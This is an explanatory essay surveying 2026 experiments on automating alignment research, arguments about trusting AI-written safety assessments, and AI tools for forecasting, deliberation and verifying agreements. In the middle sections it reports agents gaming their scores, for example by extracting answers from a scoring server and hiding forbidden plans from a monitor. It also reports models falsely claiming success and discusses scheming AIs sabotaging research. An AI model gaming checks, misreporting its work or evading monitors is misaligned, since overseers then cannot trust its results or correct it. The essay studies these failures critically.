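*Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus, proposes instead that a person stay at the center of the research. Alignment researchers would learn to think with language models trained only to predict text. The model continues a researcher's notes in several directions. She keeps the most promising branch, edits it, and lets the model continue from there. She sets the goals and direction, and draws on the model for variety and broad knowledge. Kees and janus hoped this would speed up alignment research without the need to build autonomous agents, which they thought more dangerous.

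This is closer to what Licklider and Engelbart wanted than to an automated laboratory. A persuasive branch can still mislead the researcher, but she has read every step that led to her conclusion. With agents, she sees a finished result and perhaps a summary of how they got it. However, the work can go no faster than she can read and choose, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to keep up with agents that aren't limited to human reading speed.

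### Learning from a weaker teacher

The experiments on automating alignment research began with a problem that resembles human oversight of very capable AI. Measuring how well people supervise an AI more capable than themselves is hard because nobody can reliably check its answers. Weak-to-strong supervision, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, replaces the people with a weak model. The weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers have the correct answers and use them only to test the stronger model.

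The strong student model can end up better than its weak teacher. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, the student can't learn to reproduce them and instead learns the rule behind the correct labels. But a capable student can learn systematic mistakes, just as a reward model learns the errors that human judges share. Researchers therefore look for training methods that draw out the student's existing abilities without teaching it the teacher's errors.

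They score a method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 65% recovers 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25. A method that leaves it at 58% has a PGR of −0.1. A PGR near 1 means that the strong model is close to C, which may still be low.

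Calculating C requires correct answers, so a company whose own staff are the weak teachers would have to choose a method that worked on problems with known answers and trust it to work on the rest.

### Nine agents working on one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment that gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy worked as an automated alignment researcher, an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. Each had its own sealed workspace, shared a forum and a code store with the others, and could submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR. The weak teacher had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student about four billion. Their task was to tell which of two chat responses was better.

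Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the invented accuracies above, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

People could still follow the agents' ideas. One method, which scored 0.75, discards half of the teacher's labels. It favours labels that agree with those of texts the strong model represents similarly internally, because a label that disagrees with all its neighbours is probably a mistake. Wen and colleagues called this idea alien, but said they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them.

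The agents did best with a little guidance. Each began from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on a few approaches and made much less progress. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning and then coding also hurt their progress, because it made them run full experiments before they had used a small test to check whether an idea made sense.

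The comparison with the two researchers somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the test set more like a practice set, so results on other datasets are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on other datasets, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The code score was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. The next-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse than its teacher on code.

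The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but in the technical account the method tested had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the large model's preferences too crudely. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they worked with, which may not be present elsewhere.

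The agents gamed the score in several ways, none of which the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server. With a 20-point gap and 1,000 test questions, correcting one answer raises the PGR by 0.005, so an agent that submits both possible answers to a question can tell from the scores which is right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

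Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Running the code is a sensible way to get correct labels, but it was cheating in this experiment, which was about learning from a weak teacher. An agent that bypasses the teacher provides no evidence about how people could supervise a stronger AI, and the score couldn't be used to tell whether an agent had done so.

### Ten failures that researchers can already measure

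In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) gave agents the broader job of finding ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a small open model. Public tests already exist for all ten, which include deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy (giving up a true answer because the user believes something else). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents could not just copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

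This time the researchers built in more protection against gaming. An agent had to improve three to five tests at once without seeing their questions. It had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules or didn't match the paper. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

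Each test measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40%, 30% and 20% of the gaps scores about 29%. One that closes 40%, 30% and 0% scores zero, although its ordinary average is 23%, so an agent can't make up for failing one test by doing well on the others.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that no agent knew about. The methods the researchers picked for closer study kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the untrained models in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For the original models, Petri provides the best evidence of the three, because nobody had used it to select those methods. Agents that worked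 on only one test did not find methods that carried over, which supports giving agents several.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents found something better on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. But an agent that gets a zero finds out which test it failed and fixes the method, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing a result and trying again.

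The agents' winning score was also the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and luck moved each score with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would still overstate its method's quality by about five points. The best of four human ideas would gain only about two points. The additional tests don't remove this bias from the comparison because they compare the agents' methods with an untrained model, not with the human ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. That may make agents worth using, since an agent costs roughly $4 an hour and a researcher roughly $150.

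The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. All the runs began with the same review of published research, though, so the agents always had some human ideas to work from.

One smaller experiment comes closest to the plan of having each generation align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% is probably a little high, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit. The experiment also didn't test whether the good behaviour would survive further training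 on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, counting only what the monitors caught. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. The monitors could read the agents' written reasoning, where the agents often stated the trick openly, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

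### How honest research could reach a wrong conclusion

In both experiments, somebody had decided in advance what a good result was. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with the point at which nobody can. They set sabotage aside and argue that the programme could fail even if no agent is scheming:

1. The programme has to produce a safety assessment that shows low risk and is well calibrated, so that models it rates as 1% likely to be scheming really are scheming about 1% of the time.
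2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement errs systematically.
3. Agents trained on human judgements will therefore make systematic errors that people miss, and these will be harder to find than the errors in human research.
4. Trial and error can't be relied on to expose them, because the company might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous model.
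5. So agents have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second premise depends on what the tasks are, and Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on two, the first of which is deciding what a measurement means. A company can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see what happens, so it measures substitutes, such as honesty in a test. Somebody then has to judge how well they predict behaviour outside the test. Scientists have often misinterpreted this kind of evidence. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and it took decades and very good experiments for them to abandon the idea.

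The other task is combining evidence that is less independent than it looks. Suppose ten papers each report a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and that before the tests there is a 20% chance the new model is scheming. If it passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that would let a scheming model pass every test, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Another thousand papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would be badly wrong even if each paper described its own experiment accurately.

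The August study shows how easily agents produce this kind of overlap. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own corrected answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used one family of techniques. This was harmless because a separate test decided which method worked, but it would matter more if people counted the methods as independent evidence.

The third premise compares AI research with human research, which also contains plenty of mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Agents may make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Agents' arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't follow. Agents also produce more work than people, which leaves less time to review each piece, and copies of one model share blind spots.

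The most persuasive reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice. Suppose a body of research has 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 50 errors in total and miss 50. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. Reviewers now catch only 9, so the work looks far better, but they still miss 41.

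So far, many errors in AI research are easy to catch. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time, according to figures from their developers that Bowkis and colleagues cite. These rates show that models misreport their work under pressure, but somebody knew the truth in these tests, so we can't infer from them how often a model misleads people on a question that nobody can check.

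I would expect the fourth premise to draw the most disagreement.

Some failures appear early and in milder forms. When agents attacked outside targets or tampered with their grading in 2026, developers learned that their precautions were inadequate, and nobody died. A company that takes such incidents seriously gets some of the feedback that other sciences rely on. But this works only if weaker models fail in the same ways as stronger ones. A model that behaves well until it can take control would give no such warning. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that researchers can test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people.

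Two approaches might overcome the fifth premise. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of honesty experiments, and rely on the skill carrying over. They would need to know when it carries over, which is hard to measure on tasks that nobody can mark. Alternatively, they could use debate and similar methods to split an assessment into simpler judgements. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, object that some of the parts would still need difficult judgement and that existing methods don't combine correlated probabilities well.

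The argument shows that a careful programme could go wrong without anyone noticing, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is. Most of its reasons for distrusting AI research are predictions about future agents. Its practical suggestions include hiding errors in a collection of papers to test whether other researchers, with AI help, can find them. Researchers could also ask agents to condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people have time to check, which would reduce the amount of correlated evidence they have to combine.

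### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith agrees that judging the work is a central difficulty, but thinks people could manage it by automating the research in the right order. Some research can be judged by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, people can run experiments, make predictions and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think about whether an argument is right, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, and he would automate that part first.

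The agents could then run an enormous number of experiments on the methods of judgement. They might train models on tasks people can check, test when good behaviour carries over to tasks only experts can check, and look inside the models for signs that it hasn't. People would use the results to decide how far to trust agents with conceptual work. Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies need to solve similar problems to automate other sciences, so they have commercial reasons to work on them. This reassurance is limited, because AI development could be automated before those sciences are, and a mistake in alignment may do far more harm.

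Leike goes further in trying to turn alignment into work with a measurable result. In 2022 he argued that people could start with an AI that is just good enough to help with alignment research, because judging research is easier than producing it. He also worked on the April experiment, and he and his colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing metrics that agents can improve on without gaming them. They chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution could be used to train agents on vaguer tasks, such as judging whether a research project is worth doing.

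The August results are good evidence for this position where the failure is already known. Ten vague-sounding problems, including deception, could be measured well enough for agents to make progress that held up under a different kind of test. The April results show how much depends on the measure, since agents exploited a single score in ways its designers hadn't imagined. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. If agents begin to design the measures as well, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

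Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that testable work can be separated so cleanly from judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and what counts as a failure. Each decision is small, but together they determine what the final assessment can show. Their objection is less to Carlsmith's starting point than to any expectation that the rest will follow easily. Both sides want experiments on tasks that only experts can judge, so that somebody knows whether the help worked. If agents trained on checkable tasks regularly proved reliable on these expert-judged tasks, the case for trusting them further would be much stronger.

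### A safety assessment from 2026

Companies already write safety assessments, so we can see how hard they are to write before agents take over the job. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it for security specialists, notes that the company previously rated the risk "very low" and that the new report is 186 pages long.

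One of the misalignment section's eight main claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or the results of its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" based on either experiments with deliberately harmful training or a review of how it trained the models. Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both the current test results and its experience with earlier models could be misleading for the same reason.

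Outside reviewers from METR examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

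The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. More access doesn't necessarily lead to a clear answer. When METR spent longer at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers from both organisations remained very uncertain.

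Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk about outsiders "verifying" that a company is safe. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks. An AI agent asked to write the next safety assessment would have few good examples to learn from. Anthropic has already included Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent evidence about Claude.

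### Whether a capable enough helper is already dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of superintelligence, object to an earlier step of the plan. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be so good at planning and understanding minds that it would already be dangerous. In their view, people would need to align the AI before they could trust its solution, and they have no reliable way to tell a correct solution from a convincing wrong one.

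Carlsmith replies in part that the AI helper needn't solve the whole problem alone. Many copies working quickly at the level of top human experts could do enough research to make the next system safe, and no single human expert can take over the world. He also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do alignment research at that level, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. If so, AI will be capable of useful safety research by the time it becomes dangerous, though perhaps not early enough for people to use it. A large number of fast, coordinated experts could also be dangerous even if one alone isn't.

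The 2026 experiments give Carlsmith some support. Agents made real progress on pieces of alignment research while METR still judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low. But the agents' progress was on problems with scorable results, and Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about the part of alignment research that requires deep understanding and that people can't easily evaluate. An AI that is useful for the first kind of work may still be far from able to do the second.

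A company could also try to get good research out of an AI that it doesn't trust, by confining it and checking everything it produces. Carlsmith calls this option quite scary. A scheming AI might hold back its best ideas or sabotage the work, and people would need very strong ways of judging the results, which they lack for conceptual research. If no amount of expert-level research would be enough, he thinks the only choices left are never to build superintelligence or to find much more capable human researchers first.

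METR's reason for its verdict strengthens the objection. The risk was low in July 2026 mainly because agents had limited capabilities, and agents able to do the hardest alignment research would no longer have those limits. Before relying on them, a company would need strong evidence about what they are trying to do, and Jurkovic and colleagues found the existing case weakest on that point.

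## AI tools for forecasting, public reasoning and negotiation

Governments, like companies, have to make decisions about AI before they can check the facts. Suppose a government has ten days to decide whether to back an agreement under which every major AI company waits 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one. An adviser at the ministry has to work out which of the companies' claims to believe, how likely the companies are to keep their word, and how anyone would notice if they didn't. He is as short of time and expertise as the researcher with the overnight change.

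Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that people should build tools for such decisions early instead of waiting for them to appear. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI. Their concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They reason that some uses of AI reduce this risk, that people can bring those uses forward, and that a lead of a few months can matter.

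### Why a few months might matter

Forecasting systems and fact-checkers could help people see problems coming. Other tools could help rivals reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also include tools aimed at particular dangers, such as automated safety research, better information security and screening to stop people from making pandemic viruses.

Such tools plausibly reduce risk where people would choose well if they knew more or could trust one another. They would help less where someone knowingly takes a risk because they get the profit while everyone shares the danger. In *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that people with much better tools might still disagree deeply about values.

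Even when AI models are good enough for an application, somebody still has to collect training examples, write tests that measure success, build the surrounding software, pay for computing and persuade people to use the result. A charity could speed up any of these steps, for example by collecting documented mistakes from past decisions to train a better decision adviser. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think such help might bring a fashionable application forward by only weeks or months, but one with few paying customers by many months or even years.

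Developing a protective tool a few months sooner can make it arrive before the danger it addresses instead of after. The tool's lead grows by the time saved in developing it, minus any time by which the same work brings the danger forward. Suppose a system for verifying the 60-day waits would arrive four months after companies can automate their research. Developing the system six months sooner would give governments a two-month lead, or a week less if the work also brought automated research forward by a week.

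When AI improves faster, a one-month head start covers more progress, but tools also go out of date sooner. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of earlier translation software, which deep learning made obsolete. Forethought therefore prefers investing in good datasets, which can outlast any one model, over building software around a particular model.

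### Whether the tools would arrive anyway

Differential acceleration means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It achieves nothing if the market would have supplied the same tools at the same time. For example, if a charity builds a forecasting tool, an investor who was about to fund one may put the money elsewhere. Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose tools with few paying customers.

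By that standard, forecasting now looks like a poor choice. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it, but the prospect of such profits will attract developers without any help from charities. But a system for verifying a treaty has hardly any customers until rivals want a treaty.

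Another objection is that building these tools could speed up AI progress overall. Forethought expects a negotiation tool to have very little effect, because it is far from the core of AI development. It might add to the excitement that attracts investment, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automated safety research is a harder case, because an agent that can run alignment experiments can probably also run experiments to make models more capable. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having a tool sooner against the preparation lost when AI advances sooner. Nobody has measured either, and people who think AI is already moving much too fast will want to see a large benefit.

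Forethought also favours speeding up protective tools over slowing down dangerous ones, partly because one group can speed up a tool alone, while delaying one requires everyone capable of making it to hold back. This advantage is smaller for tools that rivals have to use together. Anyone can build a verification system, for example, but it restrains only the companies that accept it. In 2025 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on accelerating useful applications, and that more than half might eventually do so.

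### Tracking who has been right before

The adviser might begin with the companies' records. In Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of plans for helping the public judge claims, a reliability tracker would work as follows:

1. It collects the public statements of a person or company.
2. It picks out specific claims and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. It compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with later events and the promises with what the person or company did.
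4. It gives a score for each kind of claim and lets readers inspect the evidence.

The adviser might find that one company reports its test results accurately but usually publishes its safety plans months late. He would learn more from this than from the company's general reputation for honesty, because the agreement depends on companies keeping their promises. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the AI checks and how thoroughly. Many readers could use the same assessment.

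People would try to game the scores. Anyone could build a perfect record by making only safe predictions, such as that next year's models will be better than this year's. Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Vague claims are harder to handle. If a company promises to release a model "responsibly", the tracker would average over several plausible meanings, so whoever chooses the meanings partly determines the score. Companies with bad scores might sue, or set up rival trackers that give them better scores.

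A related tool would trace each claim back to its source. The adviser could then see that five newspaper reports of a successful safety test all came from one press release. Mistakes accumulate along these chains of sources, though, as they do when models oversee one another in stages.

The social network X already uses AI for a simpler version of this work. Users write notes correcting misleading posts, and X displays a note only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI systems have begun to write some notes, but human readers still decide which ones appear. Forethought estimates the cost of covering a post at roughly one to ten cents, which is very little per reader if thousands of people read it. Requiring approval from both sides keeps out true notes that one side can't accept, as well as partisan ones.

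Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people are willing to claim. A company that knows a ministry will look up its broken promises has a reason to make fewer promises it won't keep.

### Forecasts and scenarios on request

The adviser also wants to know whether the companies will keep this promise. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting tool that would first turn his question into one with a definite answer, such as whether credible reports of a breach will appear before July. It would then look for similar cases, such as earlier voluntary agreements, adjust for recent news, and give him a probability. It would also explain how the narrower question differs from his own, which matters here because a breach that nobody discovers would count as compliance.

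A scenario planner would help the adviser explore what could make the agreement fail. AI models would play the companies and governments, and another model would referee, deciding what happens after each move. The system would run hundreds of simulations and look for patterns. But if 300 of 400 runs end in a breach, the adviser can't conclude that a breach is 75% likely, because the same referee judged every run. If it overestimates how ruthless companies are, another 400 runs will contain the same mistake. Forethought suggests testing planners on historical events, using models that have seen only text from before those events.

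In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience in scenario planning raised a different objection. The main value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, the reader wrote, and few people may read the resulting report. A ministry that had AI write its scenarios might lose the skill of imagining them, and might consider fewer options because people who know the situation well would no longer contribute theirs.

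### How AI forecasters compare with people

Forecasting is easier to test than most kinds of advice, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

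Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's test. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

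Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they and the current AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result. It objects that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. It also cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI that copies the market can match its accuracy without adding information, and a ministry often needs answers to questions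 that no market covers.

The company cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters gave a September 2025 cut a 100% chance before it happened, while the AI's forecast had at one point been below 90%. This one success is weak evidence that the superforecasters were better. With lower scores being better, a forecast of 100% would have scored 0 and one of 90% would have scored 0.01, but without a cut they would have scored 1 and 0.81. Forecasting 100% therefore gives a better expected score than forecasting 90% only if the true chance of a cut is above 95%.

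The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more up-to-date comparison, because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

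| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Professionals ahead by a statistically significant margin |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment had cited these tournaments as evidence that professionals lead AI "by a large margin". That was true until mid-2025 but no longer is. According to Metaculus, the 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest lead for either side remained possible. In the summer, individual people still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

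Some sceptics have changed their minds. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers them close to that level, although he has also been working with an AI forecasting company.

The adviser could therefore reasonably consult a good AI forecaster instead of a panel of experts on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence that AI can forecast how a 60-day wait would affect the next decade of AI development. The spring tournament's 297 scored questions, for example, all concerned events that Metaculus expected to settle between January and May. Forethought also points out that some of the most important questions are new enough that past frequencies offer little help.

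An earlier trial, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park et al., 2024), tested whether AI improves people's own forecasts. In it, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. Those with either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions. However, one of the advanced assistants was designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened in the past, and people who used it still did better than those with the weaker model. The quality of the advice may therefore explain only part of the gain. The trial also compared only people using different assistants, so it doesn't show that a person with an assistant forecasts better than a good AI does alone.

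### Briefings and warnings for one person

An adviser who has a forecast still has to decide what to recommend. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a briefing tool that would read the adviser's documents, ask what matters to him, work out who gains and loses from each option, and write a short summary that he could expand for more detail. Current models can already do much of this. Forethought expects them to do worst when a decision depends on unusual details, and an international agreement on AI involves many such details.

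A more intrusive tool, which Forethought calls a guardian angel, would check for mistakes as the adviser works. If he were about to tell the minister that all the companies had signed when two hadn't, it would warn him before he sent the message. It would have to be very reliable to be worth using. Suppose he writes 200 messages a week and one contains a serious mistake. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of the others, he will see about ten false alarms for each real one, and will probably start to ignore them.

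Some tools help people question their own thinking, but the people who need them most may be the least willing to use them. Forethought is particularly concerned about leaders of governments and AI companies, whose blind spots affect everyone else.

### Finding an agreement people can accept

The adviser also has to find out what the public would support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used those predictions to choose one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

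The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Since 50% would mean no preference, the AI was only slightly better at writing them, but it could write them for thousands of groups at once. The successful statements included minority criticisms as well as the majority's position. Groups often moved closer together after the discussion. However, agreeing with a statement in an experiment is much easier than accepting a policy that requires sacrifice, and a group can agree on something false.

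Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI facilitation for groups of up to 300 people. An AI would interview each person privately, map the disagreements, research disputed facts and propose next steps until most people could accept the result. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible with present technology, and some facilitation services already exist. The system would need protection from participants who lie or hide instructions to the AI in their answers.

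Negotiation is harder because each side can gain by misleading the other. In Forethought's design, each party tells its own AI delegate what it wants. The delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator, which can use both sides' secrets to look for a deal without revealing them. The delegates then bring a proposal back to the people they represent.

Suppose company A would delay a model for at least $20 million, company B would pay up to $30 million for the delay, and a mediator splits the difference at $25 million. If A claims to need $28 million, the mediator proposes $29 million, and A gains an extra $4 million by lying. But if B would pay only $26 million, the same lie prevents a deal that would have benefited both companies. Economists have proved that no mediator can completely remove the incentive to lie without giving up some mutually beneficial deals. Forethought hopes to design systems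 in which lying rarely helps, or in which a party can't easily tell when it would.

An AI delegate must also represent its user faithfully. Forethought notes that developers haven't solved the problem of models pleasing people in the moment at the expense of their real interests. It recommends starting with low-stakes decisions, such as the temperature of an office.

### Checking compliance without revealing secrets

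Even a deal that every company likes may fail if none of them can tell whether the others are keeping it. AI companies have cited this problem as a reason not to slow down, but they also have good reasons to keep their training methods from rivals. Forethought proposes that both sides hire an AI auditor to answer an agreed question, such as whether company A used a new model for research before a 60-day waiting period ended. The auditor would examine A's records, request anything that seemed missing, and tell both sides the answer and how confident it was that it had seen everything. The auditor's operator would then delete A's data.

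Each answer reveals some information, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between about a million possibilities, so the companies would have to limit the number of questions as well as agree on their wording. A could also give the auditor false records or conceal an entire data centre. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to recognise a fake environment and measuring how often they succeed. Both sides would also need evidence that the hardware was running the agreed program and couldn't leak data. Forethought considers this one of its more difficult proposals, so a government signing an agreement this year can't count on having it.

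A simpler version would help public watchdogs compare an institution's statements with its internal records. Forethought's example is Britain's Post Office, where the faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An AI could read far more records than a public inquiry and send the worst inconsistencies to people for investigation. The tool would be useful even if it missed some problems, provided people reviewed any accusations before publishing them.

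Tools for confidential deals can also help people conspire. Two companies that negotiate a delay through an AI mediator could also use it to fix prices. Officers planning a coup could find out who would join them without exposing themselves. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that technology for binding commitments would help people make credible threats. Forethought still expects careful development to do more good than harm, partly because it thinks someone will build these tools anyway, but it calls this an open question. One compromise would be to publish the terms of every deal and keep only the underlying data secret. This would expose price-fixing between companies that followed the rules, though conspirators would use a system that didn't require publication.

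### Advice that persuades

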